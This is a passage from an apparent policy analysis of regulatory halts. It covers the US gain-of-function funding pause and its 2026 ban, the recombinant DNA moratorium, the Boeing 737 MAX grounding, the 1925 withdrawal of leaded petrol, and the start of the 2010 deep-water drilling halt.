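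The government had allowed six months for the advice and three more for the policy. Each stage took about 19 months.

### The review system of 2017

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, published its new framework. Funding agencies had to send a proposal to a departmental panel if they judged that the project could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The panel weighed safety, benefits and ethics before the department considered funding the project, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). Scientists also had to show that no safer method would answer the question equally well. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts who had helped with the discussions welcomed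 the framework, but that some said it did not settle how to publish risky findings responsibly.

In its first five years the panel reviewed only three projects. It approved flu work at Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, which the public learned from a report in *Science* in February 2019. Supporters could take the small number as proof that very little research was dangerous. Critics thought funding agencies were referring too few proposals to the panel, and objected that HHS kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret. GAO found in 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, which left each agency to interpret the key test for itself.

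In an earlier case, the NIH relied heavily on researchers' own assessment of the risk. In 2016, during the pause, NIH staff asked the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, whether the pause covered its planned hybrids of bat coronaviruses. Some of that work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that the hybrids were unlikely to be more dangerous, and the NIH let it proceed on condition that it stop and report if one grew much faster than expected. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid became sicker. The viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have turned into it.

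Restrictions on federal funding also left out privately funded research. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the virus that causes Covid. The hybrid was less lethal to mice than the original strain, but the NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and needed no permission.

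It is unclear whether the pause made anyone safer. If each of the 11 projects without an exemption carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated for one laboratory, the 38-month pause prevented about 35 laboratory-years of work and avoided a 0.35 to 3.5 per cent chance of a pandemic. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the projects were less dangerous and some experiments were only delayed. On Fouchier's figures, the pause had practically no benefit.

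### From a pause to a ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that covered more experiments than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave it an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would still tell the public little about risky projects. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

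President Trump's executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended such research elsewhere until officials finished a replacement policy, which they had 120 days to write. Agency heads could grant exceptions to the 2014 pause, but this time the NIH refused to consider any, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025).

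By July 2025 the NIH had suspended more than 40 grants, and its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged 172 more in a letter. Treatment Action Group (2025), a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among those suspended. It says that most of these studies used standard techniques to find out how the bacterium resists drugs or survives the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying this research does harm even if nobody can say which treatment arrived late.

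Memoli and his critics agree that he overruled specialists. The NIH's infectious disease institute had listed projects that might fit the definition of dangerous research, then removed those it considered safe. Memoli ordered it to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to the NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The definition covered the possible consequences of research as well as the type of change, so applying it required the kind of assessment that the institute's staff had made.

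The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after its deadline. It bans federal funding for the most dangerous category of research. Borderline projects must go to a single independent board, which should normally give its advice within 90 days.

| | 2014 pause | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any biological agent |
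| Effects of concern | Worse disease or easier spread in mammals | Seven outcomes, including drug resistance, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct microbe |
| Urgent work | Agency heads could grant exceptions | Faster review of borderline projects |
| Privately funded work | A request to stop | Institutions with federal life-science funding must report it; others are encouraged to adopt similar checks |
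| Planned end | Adoption of a new policy | None, but a review at least every four years |

The 2026 policy uses federal funding to control more research than the 2014 pause did. A university that receives any federal life-science funding must check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. But according to a footnote in the policy, stopping this research at every American institution would require a new law. Trump's order had called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, along with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps, but the policy leaves the subject for a working group to explore.

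In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. The American Society for Microbiology said it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

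Although the policy has been published, the suspended projects stay paused until agencies issue guidance and the review board exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). As in 2014, researchers are waiting for the government to finish its work. The policy itself gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

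### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–76

Scientists themselves called the best-known halt in biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. One kind might spread antibiotic resistance, and the other might carry genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it.

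About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk, with the most dangerous experiments still off limits. The NIH turned this approach into binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. The halt held partly because scientists had called it before any accident and had a plan for replacing it within a year. The field was also small, and most of its members depended on the same few public funders.

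The guidelines did not cover companies. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology firms, opened in 1976, and over the next two years Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to industry. None passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Firms promised to comply voluntarily. Some local governments, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone within their boundaries.

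The race to make human insulin soon tested the NIH guidelines. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and they later destroyed the results and repeated the work. Genentech built its insulin genes chemically, which avoided the strict containment rules for human DNA that slowed its academic rivals. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, when no evidence of harm had appeared. Insulin from modified bacteria went on sale in 1982. Because the restrictions had loosened before there was much to sell, nobody needed to break a moratorium to profit from the technology.

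The guidelines still apply as a condition of NIH funding. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a policy covering biological hazards more generally (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new policy would still apply to institutions that the NIH supports, according to NIH's comparison of the two (2026).

### When the state is the customer

We can learn little from either halt about how to restrain competing firms. In 2014 the government was the main funder of the research it wanted to stop, and no company stood to lose a market. Virologists compete fiercely to publish first, but the pause held back the main American rivals at the same time. It also applied to Fouchier in the Netherlands, because the NIH partly funded his work. It could not restrain laboratories funded by foreign governments, including one in China that had published its own experiments with hybrid flu viruses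 in 2013.

In the payoff table for firms A and B, each firm gains $20 million by launching, whatever its rival does. A funder can reverse that incentive only if its funding is worth more than the firm stands to gain elsewhere. A university department that depends on grants will comply, and under the 2026 policy it has reason to be careful even with private money. A company with paying customers and willing investors can give up a government grant and continue its work.

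The funding pause was difficult to carry out even without commercial pressure. It covered about 20 projects and the researchers mostly cooperated, yet officials took over three years to write a policy and still struggled to define what they wanted to stop. Firms with billions of dollars at stake would have far more reason to exploit an unclear definition, and more legal resources to do so.

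## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing had a lot of money at stake, as airlines were flying almost 400 of the aircraft and more than 4,000 were in production or on order. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the MAX two years earlier, was one of the last authorities to ground it. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

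### An old design with new engines

In December 2010 Airbus began offering airlines the A320neo, a version of its standard short-haul jet with more efficient engines, and it quickly took market share. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, rather than designing a new aircraft. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that a redesign promised simpler regulatory approval, an earlier launch and less pilot training.

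Airlines wanted to avoid extra simulator training because it is expensive and takes pilots off the schedule. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA made 737 pilots train in a simulator before flying the plane. Any new feature that pilots might need to practise was therefore a commercial problem for Boeing.

The MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. The MAX's engines were bigger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up. So Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying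 by hand with the flaps retracted.

MCAS took its reading from one sensor and did not check it against the other. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could push the nose down again about five seconds after they released the switch. To stop MCAS, they had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

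Boeing's first version of MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if a second instrument also detected a sharp manoeuvre. After test flights in 2016, the company extended the system to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second condition. After that, one faulty sensor could put the aircraft into a dive. Boeing later told the FAA that the change had not required it to redo its analysis of possible failures, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, written by staff of the committee's Democratic majority, is the fullest account of the case and one of the harshest.

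Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would notice an MCAS malfunction within one second and respond within three. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". House investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about this test. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement, and the FAA did not require simulator training. An FAA official later recalled that Boeing had said MCAS would operate far outside normal flight.

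### Boeing employees as inspectors

The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's staff can check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the regulations. Employees at 79 manufacturers had this authority in 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *FAA defends safety inspections* (2019). Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, called the scheme "a good system" and told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

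About 45 FAA employees oversaw a Boeing unit of 1,500. In written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), the FAA called this comparison misleading because its staff supervised Boeing's system, while Boeing supervised the 1,500 individuals. There are also practical arguments for delegation, since Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, and accident rates had fallen for decades while the same arrangement was in place.

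But employees who check their own company's work depend for their pay and promotion on managers with a schedule to keep, and the regulator sees mainly what the company chooses to show it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *JATR Report to FAA* (2019) suggested that poor communication may have hidden the dangers of MCAS as it grew from a fairly benign system into a much more aggressive one. The review, conducted by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, did not oppose delegation in principle. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight.

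The FAA's draft review, written in February 2019 after the first crash, found that Boeing had broken no rules in certifying MCAS. The House investigators took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, told Congress that the certification system "is not broken" (Kerley, Kaji and Vann, 2019, *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*), though he accepted that it needed improvement. The long safety record supports his view of the system as a whole, but an approval gives little assurance of safety if the agency doesn't understand the part that can crash the aircraft.

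### Five months between two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

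The following morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. As at Three Mile Island, the crew did not know what an earlier crew had learned from surviving the same fault.

The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order for airlines to remind pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moved by itself. The directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later and began rewriting its software.

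Boeing still resisted extra training. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots only read about the revised MCAS, arguing that the differences from the older 737 did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety. In February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two leading members of the House committee, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". On 1 March the FAA agreed to test Boeing's proposal but warned that it might not be enough.

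On 10 March Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One of its sensors had failed, and MCAS had activated four times. The pilots had used the cutout switches, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand, and MCAS activated again after they restored the power.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later criticised the Ethiopian government's account of the crash (Hamilton, 2022, *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report*). The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but thought the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes. Those mistakes matter less to the case for grounding, because Boeing had designed the system to depend on pilots reacting correctly under extreme pressure.

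### The forecast of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, the FAA had estimated the risk of another crash. Its analysts used a standard method: they estimated how often the fault would occur, multiplied this by the chance that it would cause a crash, and added up the risk over the life of the fleet. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation, that airlines would eventually fly 4,800 of the aircraft, and that a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. They projected that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, there would be 15.4 fatal accidents even with the November directive in force, killing more than 2,900 people, or about 190 per crash.

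The House report puts the fleet's life at 30 years, or one predicted fatal crash about every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the fleet's life at about 45 years, or one about every three years.

Regulators expected a software fix by July 2019, so the immediate decision was whether the aircraft could fly safely for about seven more months. The FAA's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. Without a fix, 4,800 aircraft each flying for 30 years would have 15.4 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years, or about one every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft would fly only about 204 aircraft-years in seven months. On that basis, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 2 per cent.

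The answer changes dramatically if more crews fail. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in seven months | Expected deaths in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.1 | 210 |

There was already some evidence against the first row's figure of one in 100. By December 2018 investigators knew of two crews that had faced a false activation. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of a crash in the first two cases is about 2 per cent. Two cases are a tiny sample, and other crews might have coped without anyone noticing, but the agency should still have treated the figure as a guess and checked what would happen if it was wrong.

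The FAA gave several reasons for letting the aircraft fly. It told the House committee that the analysis was only one of the tools it used to make decisions, and that it had already warned pilots and required a permanent fix. Bahrami told investigators that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them. A spokesman said such analyses tend to overstate risk because they use conservative assumptions, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, but the most important assumption in this analysis was optimistic.

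Dickson also told the committee in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later wrote that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft once it had the forecast, and said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a bad forecast. The FAA would not tell his investigators which senior officials had seen the forecast. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the risk assessment method, although the agency declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

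Between the two crashes Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft, which raised the number at risk to 387.

### Three days in March

China's aviation regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying that day and wrote in a notice to foreign regulators that it had no data on which "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". By the end of 12 March, regulators in Singapore, Australia, Britain, France and Germany and the European Union's aviation agency had also suspended MAX flights. Elwell said that evening that the FAA's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

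Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two aircraft that crashed had followed similar paths. The United States grounded the MAX a few hours later (AIN, 2019).

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Let it fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | January 2023, when Chinese airlines resumed flights |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
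| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA changed its mind on 13 March, according to Bahrami's account to the House investigators. That morning, Boeing showed him the two flight paths laid over each other. It also reported that a part from the wreckage showed the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been retracted, as they had to be for MCAS to activate. He walked to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. Boeing also recommended a grounding while insisting that it had "full confidence" in the aircraft, according to Business Jet Traveler. President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon.

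The FAA issued the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), under a law that lets its head issue immediate orders in a safety emergency. It cited wreckage and satellite data that together showed "some similarities" between the crashes and suggested a possible shared cause, which it did not claim to have found. Airlines had no hearing beforehand but could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

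The law therefore required much less evidence for a grounding than the FAA demanded. The FAA could legally have grounded the MAX on 11 March, and arguably in December, when it already knew about the sensor and MCAS. The three-day wait in March did no harm because no MAX crashed in that time, but grounding the plane after the first crash would have prevented the second, which killed 157 people.

The order banned American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and banned everyone else from flying it in the United States. It let aircraft already in the air finish their journeys and allowed flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. The order did not stop Boeing from building more MAXs, and the company continued at a slower rate until January 2020, when it had about 400 finished aircraft that it could not deliver.

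### The terms for flying again

The FAA's order set no detailed conditions for returning the aircraft to service and would last until the agency decided that the emergency was over. Boeing expected to finish its software changes within weeks, but closer inspection kept revealing other problems. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software. Engineers also found wiring bundles so close together that a short circuit could, in a remote case, make the pilots lose control of the stabiliser. Boeing asked to leave the wires where they were, and the FAA refused. Workers found rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks and other interior spaces of about half the stored aircraft they inspected.

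None of those faults had caused either crash. But with hundreds of aircraft grounded and under worldwide scrutiny, the regulator had reason to examine everything. It could also insist on repairs more easily before the planes carried passengers again.

In November 2020, the FAA issued its final terms for returning the aircraft to service. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and ignores them if they disagree. It lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it limits the movement so that pilots can still control the aircraft. The terms also required an alert when the sensors disagree, revised emergency procedures and rerouted wires. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, airlines also had to test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before returning each aircraft to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator, a requirement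 Boeing had spent years trying to avoid before recommending it in January 2020.

The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 616 days after it began. No airline could resume MAX flights immediately. The FAA explained at the time that it first had to approve each American airline's training programme, and that it was keeping the power to inspect and certify every new MAX itself instead of leaving that to Boeing.

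Foreign regulators had often relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, but after the crashes they carried out their own reviews. Europe and Canada let pilots silence a false stall warning, which had distracted the crews in both accidents. The FAA did not adopt that change. Europe also got Boeing to commit to developing a third, calculated measure of the angle of attack. To regain its world market, Boeing had to satisfy foreign regulators as well as the FAA.

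### Who paid, and what Airbus gained

Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. The next month it put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and slower production. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. These figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the cost. Boeing's later losses are hard to attribute to the grounding because the pandemic would have led airlines to delay many deliveries in 2020 anyway.

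Airlines and suppliers suffered too. Southwest, which had the largest MAX fleet in America, estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income by $828 million in 2019. Passengers faced cancelled flights and fewer seats. But airlines mostly substituted older jets with good safety records, so the grounding did not push people towards something more dangerous, unlike replacing a reactor with a coal plant.

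Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 airliners in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863, making Airbus the world's largest maker of airliners. But Airbus could not easily take over Boeing's customers, because it had already sold its production of similar aircraft for years ahead. An airline that cancelled a MAX would have had to wait years for an Airbus replacement. This shortage of alternatives protected Boeing from the full commercial cost of its mistake.

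Airbus gained most in China. Major Chinese airlines have ordered or committed to buy about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. Boeing won no major order there between 2017 and May 2026, when it secured a commitment for 200 aircraft. Trade disputes between Washington and Beijing explain part of that gap, so Airbus's gains were not due to the grounding alone.

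### A new law and another grounding

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA gained more say over which of the manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf, and supervisors who put improper pressure on those employees face penalties. The law still allows the FAA to delegate this work, and Congress seems to have accepted the agency's argument that it could not do the work alone.

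The law also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by then. Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead. Boeing was still testing the two versions in May 2026 and expected to deliver the first ones in 2027.

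The next emergency resulted from a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9 aircraft the next day, this time without waiting for a second accident. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines resumed flights within days. This halt lasted less than three weeks because mechanics could see whether bolts were missing.

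Checking the existing aircraft did not fix the way Boeing built new ones, so the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month. It could enforce the limit because Boeing needs FAA approval to manufacture airliners. The cap was meant to remove Boeing's incentive to rush, since a Boeing manager had warned as early as 2018 that pressure to build faster was causing mistakes.

The cap hardly restricted output for more than a year. Extra inspections and a strike kept production well below 38 a month for most of 2024, and Boeing did not reach that rate until 2025. The cap still affected Boeing's plans, because the company had briefly built more than 50 a month before the crashes and needed to return to higher rates to reduce its debts.

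The FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 of the jets a month from October 2025. Around the same time, it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft, in alternate weeks, so that inspectors could compare the company's work with their own. In May 2026 it approved an increase to 47 a month after reviewing the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* (2026). Boeing has said it will raise the monthly rate in steps of five, about six months apart, and aims to reach 52 in 2027. Boeing's factories now limit production more than the FAA does, because a shortage of wings has slowed the move to 47, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

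## Two short halts: leaded petrol in 1925 and deep-water drilling in 2010

Leaded petrol went back on sale in the United States about a year after its maker withdrew it in May 1925. It still contained lead, whereas Boeing had to fix the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it again. Federal officials had no power to stop the sale of leaded petrol. In 2010 the government stopped new deep-water oil wells in the Gulf of Mexico but lost in court within four weeks. It had ample power over drilling but had failed to justify how it used that power. It then issued a better-argued order, which it lifted early.

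### Deaths at the refineries

A petrol engine gets more work from each gallon if it compresses the fuel and air harder before the spark, but ordinary petrol then burns too fast and the engine knocks. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that about one part in 1,300 of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 as Ethyl gasoline, and distributors supplied about 300 million gallons in just over two years. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

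Concentrated tetraethyl lead is far more dangerous than the diluted fuel because it passes through the skin and attacks the brain. In October 1924 it poisoned workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. Convulsions struck 80 per cent of those affected and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022). Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts hundreds of poisoned refinery workers and at least 17 deaths.

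New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey responded by banning leaded petrol. No other government ordered a halt during the episode, and the company could still sell the fuel elsewhere.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, worried more about the public than about the refineries. In April 1925 he warned that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. Two weeks later, on 5 May, the Ethyl Corporation stopped supplying the additive.

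### A conference that could only advise

Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, had called a conference for 20 May. He told the delegates that no federal law gave his Public Health Service authority over shipments of tetraethyl lead between states, even if it proved harmful. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) shows that the companies then carefully protected their freedom to resume sales. Two New York physicians proposed stopping distribution until a committee of experts had reported. Frank Howard of Standard Oil was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but he objected "most strenuously to this conference taking such action". The delegates settled on a resolution that praised as wise the corporation's own decision to stop sales temporarily.

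Because the corporation had stopped voluntarily under the compromise, it needed nobody's permission to start again and had no conditions to meet first.

Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, urged the delegates to pay for the study entirely from public funds, and they agreed. Henderson told them that the companies had asked him to investigate in 1922 but had dropped the idea after he and other scientists insisted on a free hand. A representative of the corporation replied that it had since asked the federal Bureau of Mines and Columbia University to run experiments.

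### Two hundred and fifty-two men

The committee of seven experts wanted to study people who had used the fuel for a long time, and found them in south-western Ohio, where some garages still had stocks. Government doctors examined 252 men in five groups without knowing which group each man belonged to, an unusual precaution at the time. They measured the lead in each man's faeces and checked his blood for stippled (spotted) red cells, which can be a sign of lead absorption. The results below come from the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

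| Men examined | Number | Exposure | Share with stippled red cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| City drivers | 36 | Exhaust from unleaded petrol | 12% |
| Utility company drivers | 77 | Exhaust from leaded petrol | 12% |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Handled unleaded petrol | About a quarter |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Handled leaded petrol | Nearly half |
| Workers at two factories | 61 | Heavy lead dust | Over 90% |

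Drivers who used leaded petrol had absorbed no more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it had absorbed somewhat more than those who didn't, and the most exposed of them excreted the most lead. But none of the men who used or handled leaded petrol had recognisable lead poisoning, and local doctors, health officers and union leaders reported no cases when asked. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

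The study was careful, but it was too small and too short for the question. It included 134 men who used or handled leaded petrol, typically for about two years. If the fuel had poisoned one user in 100 over that period, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of finding no cases in a sample of 134. The country had roughly 20 million motor vehicles, so poisoning at that rate could have affected about 200,000 drivers. All the subjects were adult men well enough to work, and nobody examined children, who are much more vulnerable to lead.

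The committee admitted that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause poisoning or chronic disease in susceptible people, and that widespread use of leaded petrol might create hazards its study could not detect. It therefore urged Congress to pay for further research and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

A second conference adopted the report unanimously. The Public Health Service drafted regulations that limited the lead in petrol and required medical checks for workers who made the additive, but each state had to decide whether to adopt them. *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), an article in the communist *Daily Worker*, reported that by September 1926 Standard Oil's filling stations had large signs announcing that Ethyl was back.

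### The cost of going back on sale

The follow-up research that the committee wanted never happened, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. The industry paid for most of the research on lead in petrol over the next four decades, and Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl corporation's medical adviser, led much of it. Rosner and Markowitz's *'Gift of God'* (1985) argues that officials and scientists were already under pressure in the 1920s to play down the danger. Yet the publicly funded study of 1925 also cleared the fuel. Independent funding could not make up for the study's deadline of about seven months, because its value would have come from following the same people for many years.

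The burden of proof also favoured the corporation. The committee looked for grounds to prohibit leaded petrol and found none, so sales resumed. Under a rule like the one Congress adopted for drugs in 1938, the corporation would have had to provide evidence that the fuel was safe. Even that might not have kept it off the market, because the harm was too slow and too widely spread to show up in a short trial. The refinery deaths had alarmed the public because they were sudden and obviously connected with the additive, but accident reports would not record children losing a few points of intelligence.

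Companies also had alternatives to lead, though Kovarik writes that executives falsely claimed there were none. Charles Kettering, the corporation's president, had told the 1925 conference that alcohols and certain other fuels could run in high-compression engines without knocking. But these would have had to make up a much larger share of the fuel, which made tiny doses of lead commercially attractive.

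From 1930 to 1976 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead, according to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*. The Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit in February 1972. The official who wrote the proposal had trouble finding scientists willing to support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency issued its rules in 1973, and the Ethyl corporation sued. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rules by five votes to four, accepting that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving harm.

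New emission controls also helped to phase out leaded petrol. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

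McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. They inferred older people's exposure largely from petrol consumption, because nobody measured blood lead nationally until 1976. Paint and water pipes also contained lead, so a ban in 1926 would not have prevented all of this damage. But even a small fraction of the damage would far outweigh what drivers saved by buying cheaper fuel.

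### Thirty-three rigs

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, failed to seal the well, and oil flowed into the Gulf until 15 July.

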